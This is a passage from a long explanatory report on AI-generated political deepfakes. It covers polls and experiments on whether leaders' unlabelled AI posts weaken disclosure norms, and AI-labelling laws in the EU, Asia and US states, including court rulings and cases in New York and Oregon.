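"Acceptable" here means that people tolerate non-disclosure, whether or not they approve of it. The argument depends on all four premises, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

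### How many people see it

By October 2025 the White House account on X, with 2.9 million followers, had published at least 14 posts involving AI since Trump's return to office, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact (2025). News coverage spread some of these posts much further. That month, 36% of Americans said they had seen the AI-generated video of Trump dropping sewage on protesters from a jet, according to YouGov's *Most Americans react negatively when shown three AI-generated videos* (2025). Only 15% had seen the one of Barack Obama's arrest, which was then three months old.

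More than a third of the country is a large audience, so the first premise holds for the most notorious posts. But viewers also have to notice that a disclosure is missing. Everyone who saw the jet video knew it was unreal, and few would have expected a label. Someone who believed the White House's picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong crying saw a violation of the disclosure norm without knowing it. People mostly learn about realistic fabrications when journalists expose them, usually quoting someone who objects. So the cases that could best teach people that leaders hide their use of AI tend to reach them along with criticism.

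Many voters also think they have seen undisclosed AI in ordinary campaign ads. Rafferty (2026) reported in *Scripps News poll* that 43% of voters said AI ads had fooled them during the midterm campaign, though an earlier headline on the story gave 40%. The true share could be higher, because voters who still believe a fake won't report being fooled, or lower, because some who said yes may have seen a genuine clip and later heard that it was false. The ads also came from sponsors of every rank, so the poll is evidence that voters think concealment is common, but not that high-status people gave them that impression.

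### What people conclude about everyone else

Powerful institutions can change what people think others believe, and the clearest evidence concerns the US Supreme Court's 2015 ruling in favour of same-sex marriage. For Tankard and Paluck (2017), *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, researchers gave more than 1,600 people different articles about the case before the decision, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. One version said that the Court would probably rule in favour. People who read it perceived more public support for same-sex marriage and became more favourable to it themselves.

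Tankard and Paluck also questioned 1,063 people in five waves before and after the real ruling. This time, participants thought that other Americans had become more supportive, but their own opinions did not change. Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?* reports the same pattern among both liberals and conservatives, and in a separate set of data. The five-wave study is the better guide to how a public event affects opinion, since an opinion given minutes after reading an article may not last.

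A president's AI post is a much less clear signal than the Court's ruling, which decided the question the researchers asked about. A president who posts an unlabelled picture has not said that labels are unnecessary, so viewers have to work out what his conduct implies about other people, and may decide it implies nothing. Katherine Ognyanova, a communication scholar at Rutgers University, told PolitiFact that the regular spread of deepfakes from the Oval Office was unprecedented. Someone who sees Trump as an exception in this way has little reason to think that governors and companies behave as he does.

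Institutions can also move perceptions away from their own position. After the Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, Americans came to perceive more public support for abortion, perhaps because news coverage gave opponents of the ruling so much space. Eric Hehman of McGill University and his colleagues found that in the 15 states that had not legalised same-sex marriage themselves, anti-gay bias had been falling but rose after the marriage decision, Inverse reported. Much of the coverage of the arrest photograph was about people objecting to it, so that coverage could have made a disclosure norm look stronger.

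Polls show that a viewer who infers general tolerance is wrong. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports that 86% of 2,509 adults surveyed in February 2026 wanted a law requiring labels on publicly distributed deepfakes. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) reports that about 74% of 1,000 adults surveyed in May thought campaigns should always have to disclose when AI wrote or generated their messages, and 3.5% thought they should never have to. But mistaken beliefs can still guide conduct. Bicchieri's normative expectations are beliefs about what others think, and these polls asked people only for their own views, so a voter could want labels and still believe that most other voters had stopped caring.

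The belief that non-disclosure is common therefore has some support, mostly from the Scripps poll. There is no direct support for the belief that others tolerate it, and the court studies suggest that a leader's conduct could strengthen or weaken that belief.

### Whether the belief changes conduct

The best evidence for the third premise comes from research on the 2016 presidential election. In Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2017), *From Extreme to Mainstream*, participants could earn a reward by authorising a donation to an anti-immigration organisation. Before the election, about 54% accepted when they expected their choice to be anonymous, but about 34% did when they expected the surveyor to know. The gap disappeared when participants received information that raised their estimates of Trump's popularity, and also after he won. The sample was 1,600 people, according to the American Economic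 Association's *Mainstreaming the extreme* (2020).

In a second experiment, participants divided money with a person who held a political view they disagreed with. They judged the person less harshly for expressing the view publicly if most people around that person shared it. People are also more willing to act publicly on a view that others might condemn when they expect some people to share it.

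Campaigns are in a similar position. Many have a private reason to leave off the label, so a sign that nobody minds any more could lead them to do so without changing anyone's opinion of honesty. But Trump's win, which reflected millions of votes, showed participants how many others agreed with him, whereas an unlabelled picture shows only what one sender did. The nearest equivalent in 2026 was probably the news that only about a quarter of the AI ads researchers found had a disclaimer, since consultants could see from it that most of their competitors were not disclosing.

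A school experiment shows more directly that some people's conduct has more influence than others'. Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow (2016), in *Changing Climates of Conflict*, studied 56 schools with 24,191 students. They mapped who paid attention to whom, then encouraged randomly chosen groups of 20 to 32 students, in randomly chosen schools, to take a public stand against conflict. Over a year, disciplinary reports of conflict were 30% lower in those schools than in the others. The effect was larger where the group happened to include more of the students their peers paid the most attention to.

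The result supports the idea that people learn norms by watching prominent members of their community. But those students knew each other in person, while most people see a president only on a screen. The experiment also used prominent people to strengthen a norm rather than weaken one. If status works the same way for AI disclosure, a president who labelled every synthetic image would help build the norm.

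The most relevant experiments on AI suggest that acceptance is not growing. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, ran three studies with more than 7,600 Americans between April and June 2024. In April they asked 1,199 people about fifteen uses of AI by campaigns. About 68% thought that a deepfake attacking an opponent violated campaign norms, compared with 53% for transcribing recordings and 48% for deciding where to send resources. No obvious rule forbids transcription, so part of the measure must be a general dislike of AI in politics. Only the gap of 15 to 20 points between the deepfake and the other two uses can reflect a specific objection to deception.

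In June, Jungherr and colleagues gave 1,985 people either no information or a short text about one kind of AI use. Participants who read about deceptive uses were more worried and more likely to see a norm violation than every other group. This is the opposite of what would be expected if hearing about other people's deception made it seem normal. However, one short text can't reproduce years of exposure, and this one described campaigns in general without naming a leader the reader admired.

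Consultants matter more than voters here because they decide whether an ad gets a label. AAPC, their trade association, surveyed about 200 of its members on the same hypothetical cases in spring 2025 and again in March 2026. The table shows how many thought each use of AI was ethical or unethical, according to AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026).

| Hypothetical ad | Ethical, 2025 | Ethical, 2026 | Unethical, 2025 | Unethical, 2026 |
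|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic audio of a candidate's printed quote, disclosed | 42% | 48% | 46% | 40% |
| The same audio, not disclosed | 10% | 14% | 84% | 76% |
| Invented "typical supporters", disclosed | 21% | 21% | 73% | 69% |
| The same supporters, not disclosed | 3% | 5% | 96% | 91% |

The share of consultants calling the undisclosed audio unethical fell by eight points, which is near the limit of what chance could produce with samples this small. The disclosed version also became more acceptable, by six points, so the consultants seem to have become more accepting of the technique. They valued a label about as much as before. Disclosure added 32 points to the share calling the audio ethical in 2025 and 34 points in 2026.

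Familiarity probably explains some of the shift. The share of members who use AI daily at work rose from 34% to 57%. In 2026, 17% of daily users thought the undisclosed audio was ethical, compared with 10% of the others. If daily use causes that difference, the rise in use would explain about 1.6 points (0.23 × 7) of the 4-point increase in the share calling it ethical. Among the public, however, surveys by Bentley University and Gallup show Americans growing cooler towards AI even as they got to know it better.

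Labels also seem to matter much more to consultants than to voters. A label nearly halves the share of consultants who call a synthetic voice unethical. Greenwood (2026), in *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics*, reports an October poll of 1,568 likely voters for AAPC's foundation. In that poll, 84% found an AI voice imitating the campaign's own candidate unacceptable, and 80% did if the campaign disclosed it. For a fake video of an opponent, the figures were 95% without a notice and 93% with one. Voters therefore object more to the fake itself than to the missing label, and a president who makes unlabelled fakes routine would have to overcome both objections.

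One Democratic consultant who had judged the Pollies, an industry awards competition, nevertheless reported in the survey that some entries used generative AI to create falsified video of opposing candidates. Consultants who submit such videos for a prize evidently expect their peers to admire the work. This is better evidence of a changing norm inside the profession than the president's posts, but it comes from one person's account, which doesn't mention whether the videos carried labels.

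So the third premise is well supported for public conduct in other areas but has barely been tested for AI disclosure. Its claim about what people personally accept has less support, since the same-sex marriage ruling did not change opinions and the AI experiment increased disapproval.

### Who pays for the backlash

Jungherr and colleagues tested the fourth premise with 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents. One group read about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates, another read about deceptive uses by Republican candidates, and a control group read nothing. Partisans recognised their own side's conduct as a violation, but they liked their party no less than the control group did. Independents did not change their ratings of the party either, and neither did supporters of the opposing party, perhaps because they already rated it so low. The researchers also ran tests that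 could rule out a substantial change in any group.

In Verasight's poll, about 45% of respondents said they would be less likely to support a candidate whose campaign wrote its materials with AI, 11% said more likely and 44% said it would make no difference. But people often predict their own votes badly, and the poll did not ask them to weigh AI use against party loyalty or policy. The New York University experiment described earlier did find a penalty, but it used invented candidates with no record and no loyal supporters. A newcomer may therefore risk losing votes by using AI openly, while an established party or a president risks much less.

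A campaign can keep the benefit of a deceptive AI ad while developers and honest users of AI face the resulting demands for restrictions. In the June study, 38% of people who read about deceptive campaigning wanted an immediate halt to the development and use of powerful AI, compared with 29% of those who read nothing. The nine-point gap has a margin of error of about six points, so the effect is real but its size is uncertain. In the partisan study, Democrats became more supportive of a halt whichever party was accused of deception.

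Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thinks campaigns still run a risk. She told Axios in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that the left and right both seem to distrust AI, and that Ken Paxton might have done better to rely on his opponent's real quotes. Commercial brands appear to be more exposed, since shoppers can switch brands more easily than voters can switch parties. In July 2026, 78% of British adults said they would trust a brand less if it used AI-generated actors, according to YouGov's *Half of Britons have seen AI-generated actors in ads* (2026).

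The fourth premise therefore combines two claims. Senders with loyal supporters do seem to escape punishment, but public approval has not outweighed disapproval in any of these results. In the October 2025 poll, 70% disapproved of Trump's jet video and 20% approved, as The Hill's *Most Americans share negative view of Trump AI posts* also reported. If each approver became more tolerant of such posts and each disapprover less tolerant, the approvers would have to shift more than 3.5 times as far as the disapprovers (70 ÷ 20) for average tolerance to rise.

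Seeing high-status people go unpunished may be enough to spread non-disclosure, even if the social norm against it stays the same. In the previous section's example of two campaigns, disclosure was the better choice only when the chance of being caught multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeded 0.5. A consultant who watches a president get caught and lose nothing will lower her estimate of that loss. She can then drop the label while still believing that everyone disapproves. A fine would restore the loss, whereas persuading the public that labels matter would give her no new information.

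### Why breaking the rule openly can pay

Some supporters may go further and reward the violation. In *The Authentic Appeal of the Lying Demagogue*, Hahl, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2018) argued that voters can find a politician authentic even when they know he is lying. In their account, a flagrant lie breaks a rule that the political establishment claims to uphold. Voters who think the establishment is illegitimate can take the lie as proof that the speaker is on their side, since he has made himself unwelcome among the people they resent. In online experiments about an invented college election, participants from an aggrieved group found a lying, rule-breaking candidate more authentic when the existing leadership seemed illegitimate, but not when it seemed legitimate.

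The White House's reply about the arrest photograph, "The memes will continue", and the Senate Republicans' mockery of critics who "pearl clutch" both fit this account well. Both dismissed the people who object. Neither would have worked as a gesture if the fakes had gone undetected, because supporters can only enjoy a violation they know about.

This theory poses a problem for the four-premise argument. Supporters can reward a leader for defying the disclosure norm only if the norm still exists and opponents still care about it. Rewarded violations are therefore a sign that the norm is contested, and the reward should shrink as people come to see unlabelled fakes as normal. The theory also predicts no reward for quiet concealment, which is what most unlabelled campaign ads involve. A sponsor who replaces stock footage with an AI-generated handshake and says nothing isn't trying to shock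 anyone.

### A party effect or a general one

If leaders' conduct affects whether people accept non-disclosure, it may do so mostly within their own party. The president's side would then become more relaxed about non-disclosure, while the other side could become stricter, since each group looks to a different reference network. In a national average, this would look like a general effect that made every campaign and voter more relaxed. The two would differ greatly after a change of government, when a party effect could reverse but a general one would persist.

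The Supreme Court's same-sex marriage ruling had a general effect on perceived norms, but the Court then had some standing with both parties. A White House account has less. *State of the facts 2026* (2026) is a report by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. It found that the share of Republicans who trusted federal agencies a great deal or quite a bit rose from 26% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, while the share of Democrats who did fell from 72% to 41%. People's trust depends on who is in charge, so whose conduct they take as a guide probably does too.

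The main evidence for a party effect is that Republican sponsors accounted for 81% of the AI ads that researchers had found by October 2026. Travis Ridout told Rogelberg that Republican voters accept AI ads more readily because leaders such as Trump support the industry. This explanation is narrower than the four-premise argument, since it concerns support for AI and would hold even if Trump had labelled every image he posted.

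Survey data give this idea modest support. In June and July 2026, 22% of Republicans expected AI to affect the country positively over ten years and 36% negatively, compared with 15% and 41% of Democrats, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Republicans were a little less negative than Democrats, but more of them were still pessimistic than optimistic. Between the survey's two waves, about four months apart, Republican opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 39% to 54%, even though Trump was promoting the building boom. Opposing a nearby data centre is different from objecting to an AI-generated ad, but the change shows that Trump's endorsement doesn't determine what his voters think about AI.

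Republican and Democratic voters hardly differ on disclosure. The Program for Public Consultation found that 89% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats wanted compulsory labels on deepfakes. Political consultants differ somewhat more. In a 2026 survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, 68% of Republican members and 81% of Democratic members thought it was unethical to use AI-generated audio of a candidate's quote without disclosing it, though each group had fewer than 100 people.

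According to Axios, Democrats had largely kept AI out of their ads as of April, and many of the party's operatives worried about privacy and about what AI could do to their own jobs. Those worries may help explain the party's restraint, but they are unrelated to presidential posts and concern the use of AI, not its disclosure.

### Rival explanations

Three other causes could produce a flood of unlabelled AI-generated political content without any influence from high-status people, and each leads to a different prediction.

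| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Leaders' example | Disclosure falls after a widely seen unlabelled post, mostly among people who look up to the sender |
| Cheaper and better tools | AI ads multiply in both parties and in commerce, while the share with labels stays much the same |
| No federal rule | The same sponsor labels ads in states that require it and omits labels elsewhere |
| Disclosure penalty | Labels go missing where sponsors expect them to cost most, whatever leaders do |

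Cheaper tools best explain the growth in AI ads. In an April 2026 ad, a Republican group portrayed Sherrod Brown, a Democrat seeking to return to the Senate, as a guest who wouldn't leave a birthday party, stabbing at a half-finished cake. Shuham (2026), in *Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'?*, notes that recent tools let campaigns make lifelike ads like this quickly and cheaply. These ads may also be as persuasive as conventional footage. Utah Valley University researchers tested deepfakes on 632 people and found that they could sway opinion as effectively as real media, according to KSL NewsRadio (2026). But better tools don't explain why campaigns fail to disclose their use of AI, because adding a line of text costs almost nothing.

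There was no federal disclosure rule at any time between 2022 and 2026, so the lack of one explains the level of disclosure better than it explains any change. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Ridout and Franz, 2026) connects the missing disclosures to the patchwork of state laws. That patchwork must account for part of the problem, but it can't account for all of it if sponsors also omit labels in states that require them. The national totals do not separate those states from the rest.

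The disclosure penalty is the most direct explanation for why sponsors don't label their use of AI. AAPC's foundation found that an AI notice made viewers more distrustful of a political ad even if the ad contained no AI, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. A consultant who knows this has a reason to omit the label that has nothing to do with the president. The penalty also fits the small group of Texas ads described earlier, in which sponsors labelled obvious parodies more often than convincing scenes. But the penalty would have discouraged disclosure from the beginning, so if disclosure really fell during 2026, something else must have changed, such as the number of less cautious sponsors.

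The timing does not favour the leaders' example over these alternatives. DeSantis's campaign published its unlabelled pictures of Trump and Anthony Fauci in 2023, before Trump's posts had become routine. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* reports that researchers had found 33 AI ads by late May 2026, 20 of which had first run since the start of April. These 20 began more than five months after the jet video and over two months after the arrest photograph, but they also ran close to the primaries and followed rapid improvement in video tools. The leaders' example could have taken months to have an effect, so the dates don't rule it out, but they fit the election calendar at least as well.

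### A study that could tell them apart

No published experiment appears to have shown people a leader's undisclosed AI post and then measured what they thought others would accept. The YouGov poll came closest, but it recorded reactions to three videos without a control group. A better test could combine an experiment with records of real ads.

Researchers would recruit equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and assign them at random to four groups. The first would see no AI post. The second would see a realistic AI picture that the president had posted without a label, and would then learn that it was AI-generated. The third would see the same picture from an unknown account and would also be told afterwards. The fourth would see the president's post with a clear label. If the president's status matters, his unlabelled post should have a larger effect than the unknown account's.

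Every participant would then estimate how many campaigns disclose AI use and how many voters think they should, with a small payment for accuracy. These answers would measure the two beliefs in the second premise. Next, they would make a short campaign post around an AI image, with a bonus if other people found it persuasive, and choose whether to add a label. That choice would measure conduct, which opinion polls do not.

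Researchers could test the disclosure penalty in the same experiment by telling a random half of each group that labels barely reduce persuasion. If fear of the penalty drives non-disclosure, this half should label more, whichever post they saw. If the president's example drives it, the main differences should be between the groups that saw different posts. If participants label less without changing their estimates of what others do and think, that would suggest they are making the calculation about impunity described above.

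The sample would have to be large. Suppose half of participants would normally add a label and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change, at the usual 5% significance level. Each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

people. Four groups in each of two parties would require about 12,500. Showing that the effect on Republicans differs from the effect on Democrats by five points would take roughly twice as many, which may be why researchers usually report a national average and leave the party question open.

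Researchers could learn little about tools or laws from the experiment, so the second part would use the monthly random samples of political ads proposed earlier. They could compare ads by the same sponsor in states with and without a disclosure law, and track whether disclosure fell after prominent unlabelled posts or the release of new video tools. They would also have to report results separately for each party and for realistic and cartoonish ads.

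A fabricated photograph might also keep misleading people after the researchers explain at the end that it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky found that many people kept relying on a deepfake confession after a warning that it was fake. The researchers should therefore choose pictures that accuse nobody, such as an invented crowd or a ceremony that never took place.

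## Laws that made disclosure compulsory

The only penalty for breaking a pledge to disclose AI use is public embarrassment, and a politician with loyal supporters suffers little of it. Between September 2025 and August 2026, governments in Asia, Europe and the United States introduced legal penalties for non-disclosure. The main laws differ in whether they bind the company that makes the generator, the person who publishes the result, or the platform that displays it.

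| Law | Applies from | Who must act | Main duty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | AI services, platforms and users | Visible labels and metadata | Set by existing laws |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | AI businesses | Tell users and label generated output | Up to 30 million won, after a grace period of at least a year |
| India's amended IT Rules | 20 February 2026 | AI tools and platforms | Prominent label and lasting metadata | Platforms can lose legal immunity for users' posts |
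| New York's synthetic performer law | 9 June 2026 | Advertisers | Conspicuous notice | $1,000, then $5,000 for each later violation |
| California's AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | Generators with over 1 million monthly users | Hidden marks, an optional visible label and a free detector | $5,000 per violation per day |
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for marking by older systems | Makers and professional users of generators | Machine-readable marks, and visible labels on deep fakes and some text | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

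### The EU's two duties

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets disclosure duties for two groups. Providers, the companies that put generators on the market, must mark their output in a form that software can detect. Deployers, who use generators for professional purposes, must tell the audience when they publish a deep fake. They must also label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Someone who posts a fake from a private account for fun has no such duty. For an advertisement, the duty usually falls on the agency rather than its client, according to an Austrian industry guide that Rijo cites.

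A hidden mark does not replace the required label. According to the law firm William Fry, people must be able to perceive the label without technical tools or any special action. An advertiser therefore probably can't rely on a notice inside a menu, where Google and Meta put many of theirs.

In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers whose systems were already on the market before 2 August four more months, until 2 December, to start marking output. Deployers got no extension, so a political party that used an older generator had to label its deep fakes from August even if the generator's maker had not begun marking files. Nobody has to label material published before August, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026).

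Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized ones. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million, and one with €40 million a fine of €1.2 million. The July regulation also lets the EU's AI Office fine a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it defies the office's orders. The office supervises companies that build both a model and the product based on it, as well as AI built into very large platforms. National authorities supervise most other publishers, including political parties.

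### What the EU counts as a deep fake

The law writes "deep fake" as two words and does not limit it to fakes of real people. It covers AI-generated or manipulated images, audio and video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. In guidelines issued on 20 July, the European Commission (2026) reads "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist. Applied to the five test files, the rules work out as follows:

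1. The photograph with one object removed needs a label if the removal changes what the picture means. The guidelines treat deleting a background as standard editing, but not removing an object or a person in a way that changes the meaning.
2. The cartoon of a politician as a toddler needs no label, because nobody would take it for authentic. Its generator still has to mark the file.
3. The speech the candidate never gave needs a label.
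4. The AI footage of a handshake probably needs one too, although neither person exists, because two such people plausibly could.
5. The chatbot's press release needs a label if it informs the public on a matter of public interest, unless someone reviewed it and took responsibility for it.

The looped clip of President Biden falls outside Article 50 because its maker did not use AI. The law has the same gap that the Oversight Board criticised in Meta's policy in 2024.

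EU rules still require people who publish evidently satirical or artistic deep fakes to disclose them, but let them do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work, according to Munch (2026) in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. William Fry adds that the guidelines set strict limits on this concession. American states mostly let satire go unlabelled, and their courts have pushed them in that direction.

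### A voluntary code attached to a law

Article 50 requires marks that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but does not name a technology. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), written by independent experts and published on 10 June, specifies which marks to use. Providers who sign it agree to mark most files with at least digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Ordinary text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text doesn't need one.

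IPTC (2026) notes that the code does not name C2PA, but that no other technology meets the code's description of the metadata. Signatories also promise to give the public free detection tools and to connect them by February 2027, so that fact-checkers no longer have to try each company's detector in turn.

Signing the code is voluntary, but signatories that use it to comply with Article 50 must meet the measures marked "will", and the authorities monitor those measures. According to the July regulation, such codes do not create a presumption that signatories obey the law. The European Commission tells signatories that they can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, while companies that don't sign may have to compare their own measures with the code and answer more requests for information. Signing therefore reduces a company's paperwork and uncertainty more than its liability. The code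 is still much firmer than the White House pledge of July 2023, which no authority could enforce.

By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, 103 of them as providers, according to the European Commission (2026). Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed as providers. Adobe, TikTok, Midjourney and xAI, the maker of Grok, did not, although they are still bound by Article 50 if they offer generators in the EU. The 219 signatories of the part on visible labels include news sites, advertising agencies, the National Bank of Romania and a Romanian county council. No political party appears on the list.

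### California, Asia and New York's advertisements

California's AI Transparency Act applies to companies whose image, video or audio generators have more than a million monthly users. They have to embed a hidden disclosure in each file, offer users a visible label and provide a free public detector. Someone who generates a fake can decline the visible label. A 2025 amendment moved the law's start from January 2026 to the same day in August as the EU's rules, and added duties for large platforms from January 2027 and for camera makers from 2028.

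China's rules apply to AI services, platforms and users. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued them in March 2025, Rijo reports, and they require both visible labels and metadata. Platforms must check uploads and label a post as AI-generated if the metadata confirms it, as possibly AI-generated if only the uploader says so, and as suspected if there is no metadata or declaration but the platform finds other traces. These three notices are more informative than a single label because they show viewers how strong the evidence is. Users can obtain files without a visible label if they accept responsibility for adding one, and the AI service keeps a record of the request.

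In October 2025, India's government proposed that labels cover at least 10% of a picture's surface. The final rules of February 2026 dropped that figure and require a prominent label instead. Large social media platforms must have users declare synthetic content, and must check those declarations with technical tools. YouTube, TikTok and Meta already asked for declarations, but a platform that ignores undeclared fakes in India now risks losing its protection from lawsuits over what users post. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires AI businesses to put a clear notice on realistic fakes, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

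New York's advertising law requires advertisers to disclose conspicuously when they know an ad contains a synthetic performer, meaning an AI-generated figure that looks like a human performer but not like any identifiable person. The Guess model in *Vogue* would fall under this law today, and the small print that critics found easy to miss might not be conspicuous enough. The law doesn't cover the White House's picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong, which showed a real person and wasn't an advertisement. Its fines are small for a national brand, whose campaign can cost far more than $5,000, so the main deterrent is probably bad publicity.

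### State laws on election deepfakes

Without a federal rule, states regulated AI in political ads themselves. Counts of these laws vary with the date and method. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, reported in June that more than 30 states had passed some such law. Pluribus News' *Midterms put deepfake election laws to test* gives Public Citizen's July count of 31, and Axios' *Michigan confronts AI election deepfakes* (2026) cites about 29 laws in effect in August.

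Wiley Rein divides the laws into three types:

- Disclaimer laws, the most common, require a clear label that viewers can see or hear. Colorado and Washington also require a tag in the file's metadata. For ads within its scope, California's AB 2355 prescribes the sentence "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", according to WashU Law's *Political Media*.
- Prohibitions forbid realistic impersonation meant to deceive voters. Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026) reports that Minnesota and Texas ban political deepfakes for a set period before an election, while Maryland does so all year. In Minnesota a label is no defence.
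- Likeness laws let people sue over AI depictions of themselves made without permission, much as they might sue over a trademark. Montana and Virginia have such laws, and some states exempt political campaigns.

A likeness law protects the person shown even if every viewer knows the image is fake, whereas a disclaimer law protects the audience and lets the ad run. In Texas, for example, Paxton's ad about Talarico carried a label that state law did not require, and the label would not have protected Paxton if a court had found that the ad broke the state's ban.

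Enforcement also varies by state. The depicted candidate can sue the sponsor in most states, anyone can sue in California, and only the state can act in Maryland. Penalties range from small fines to prison. Letting opponents sue should make challenges to unlabelled ads more likely, because rival campaigns watch each other's ads closely and want them off the air, while an election office may have only a few investigators.

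Michigan requires disclaimers on AI-generated political content. Representative Matthew Bierlein, a Republican and one of the law's sponsors, thinks it prevented worse ads. He told Michigan Public that an AI ad making puns on the name of Mike Cox, a candidate for governor, could easily have been a realistic video with serious and damaging statements. He may be right, but campaigns in states without such laws also made plenty of obvious caricatures.

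### How the courts limited them

The First Amendment to the US Constitution gives political speech its strongest protection. A government that restricts speech because of its content generally has to show that its law serves a compelling purpose and restricts no more speech than necessary. Laws in California and Hawaii failed on First Amendment grounds, and the law firm Wiley Rein attributes both failures to a lack of proper exemptions for satire.

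The California case began with Christopher Kohls, who made a parody campaign video in 2024 with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. The state then passed AB 2839, which restricted materially deceptive election content and allowed satire only with a label. The label had to be as large as the largest other text in the video, and Judge John Mendez found that it would have filled the screen in Kohls's video. He blocked most of the law in October 2024, leaving only a requirement for spoken disclosures in audio recordings, and struck it down in August 2025. He reasoned that the state could rely on narrower remedies and that people could answer a false or mocking video with their own speech. He also struck down a companion law that ordered large platforms to remove or label such material, because federal law shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

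Supporters of labels can reasonably reply that in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld rules requiring sponsors to identify themselves in political ads, so a state may sometimes compel a campaign to add information. A short notice about AI is a similar burden. But knowing who paid helps viewers judge any ad, and they may not need to know that AI drew a joke. The argument is therefore strongest for realistic fakes. A law that required labels only on those, with modest size requirements, would have a much better chance in court than California's had.

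A state disclosure law needs a satire exemption to survive in court, but the exemption makes the law harder to enforce. Much of the AI material in the 2026 campaigns was caricature, and sponsors in the first test cases relied on the exemption.

### Blakeman's ads in New York

In his campaign for governor of New York, Bruce Blakeman posted at least 17 videos that appeared to contain AI-generated content between 1 January and 17 July 2026. *Democrats file complaint over Blakeman's AI-generated campaign ads* (Hughes, 2026) describes videos that show Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City mayor Zohran Mamdani as *South Park* characters, thieves and furniture movers. Many of the videos disclosed the use of AI at the end, but some did not. The campaign evidently knew how to add labels, so its inconsistent use of them is hard to explain as a principled objection.

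New York allows AI in campaign ads but requires disclosure of "materially deceptive media", with an exemption for parody and satire. In July, ABC7 New York's *Bruce Blakeman faces backlash for AI political ads* (2026) quoted the Hochul campaign calling the ads "straight up lying". On 10 August, Jay Jacobs, who chairs the state Democratic committee, filed a complaint with the State Board of Elections, alleging that Blakeman had broken the disclosure law and paid for the ads with public matching funds. Blakeman's campaign accused Hochul of trying to distract from taxes and utility bills, and the board declined to comment.

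Three weeks later, 404 Media reported on a Blakeman video styled as a prescription drug commercial. *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026), an Associated Press article, describes the opening as looking like a typical campaign ad, with Mamdani and Hochul introducing themselves as they stroll through a sunny park. A voiceover then calls Hochul a "political delusion pill". Small text identifies the sponsor throughout the 43-second video, but nothing mentions AI.

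Blakeman has a plausible satire defence, since the mock commercial is a familiar comic form and most viewers who heard the whole voiceover would notice the joke. But someone who scrolled away after the first few seconds would have seen two realistic politicians and no disclosure notice. The legal question is whether the exemption depends on the whole video or on what such a viewer sees. A ruling would have given other campaigns guidance, but no decision by the board appears to have become public before the election.

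### Lockwood's videos in Oregon

Oregon's 2024 disclosure law, Senate Bill 1571, was first tested in 2026, when Jonathan Lockwood, who was seeking the Republican nomination for a seat in Congress, posted several unlabelled AI videos on Facebook. *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (VanderHart, 2026) describes one in which Governor Tina Kotek, with glowing red eyes, and Representative Janelle Bynum, with claws, menace terrified children at a Satanic ritual. The video had more than 300,000 views by early July.

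On 15 May, Mary Doyle, a Democratic candidate in another district, asked the secretary of state's office to investigate. Lockwood lost his primary that month. The investigation was still open in July. If officials conclude that he broke the law, they can take him to court, where a judge could fine him up to $10,000. Lockwood denies breaking the law, calls it unconstitutional and points to its exemption for satire and parody.

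He may not need the exemption. The law applies to depictions that "a reasonable person would believe" show real conduct that did not occur, and hardly anyone would believe the ritual took place. Commenters spotted the AI immediately. The state's other open investigation is less sensational but could be more revealing. It concerns a candidate for the Deschutes County Commission who may have used AI-generated images of herself. Voters could easily mistake such images for photographs, and it would be hard for her to call them satire.

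Neither Lockwood nor Blakeman appears to have been penalized so far. Even Oregon's maximum fine of $10,000 would have been small beside a major campaign's budget. It is less than 2% of the average spending on an undisclosed AI ad in the Wesleyan group's September count, so a sponsor certain of being fined could treat it as a minor production cost. Faster orders to label or remove an ad would matter more, because a fine imposed after the vote comes too late to inform voters.

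### The first check on AI companies

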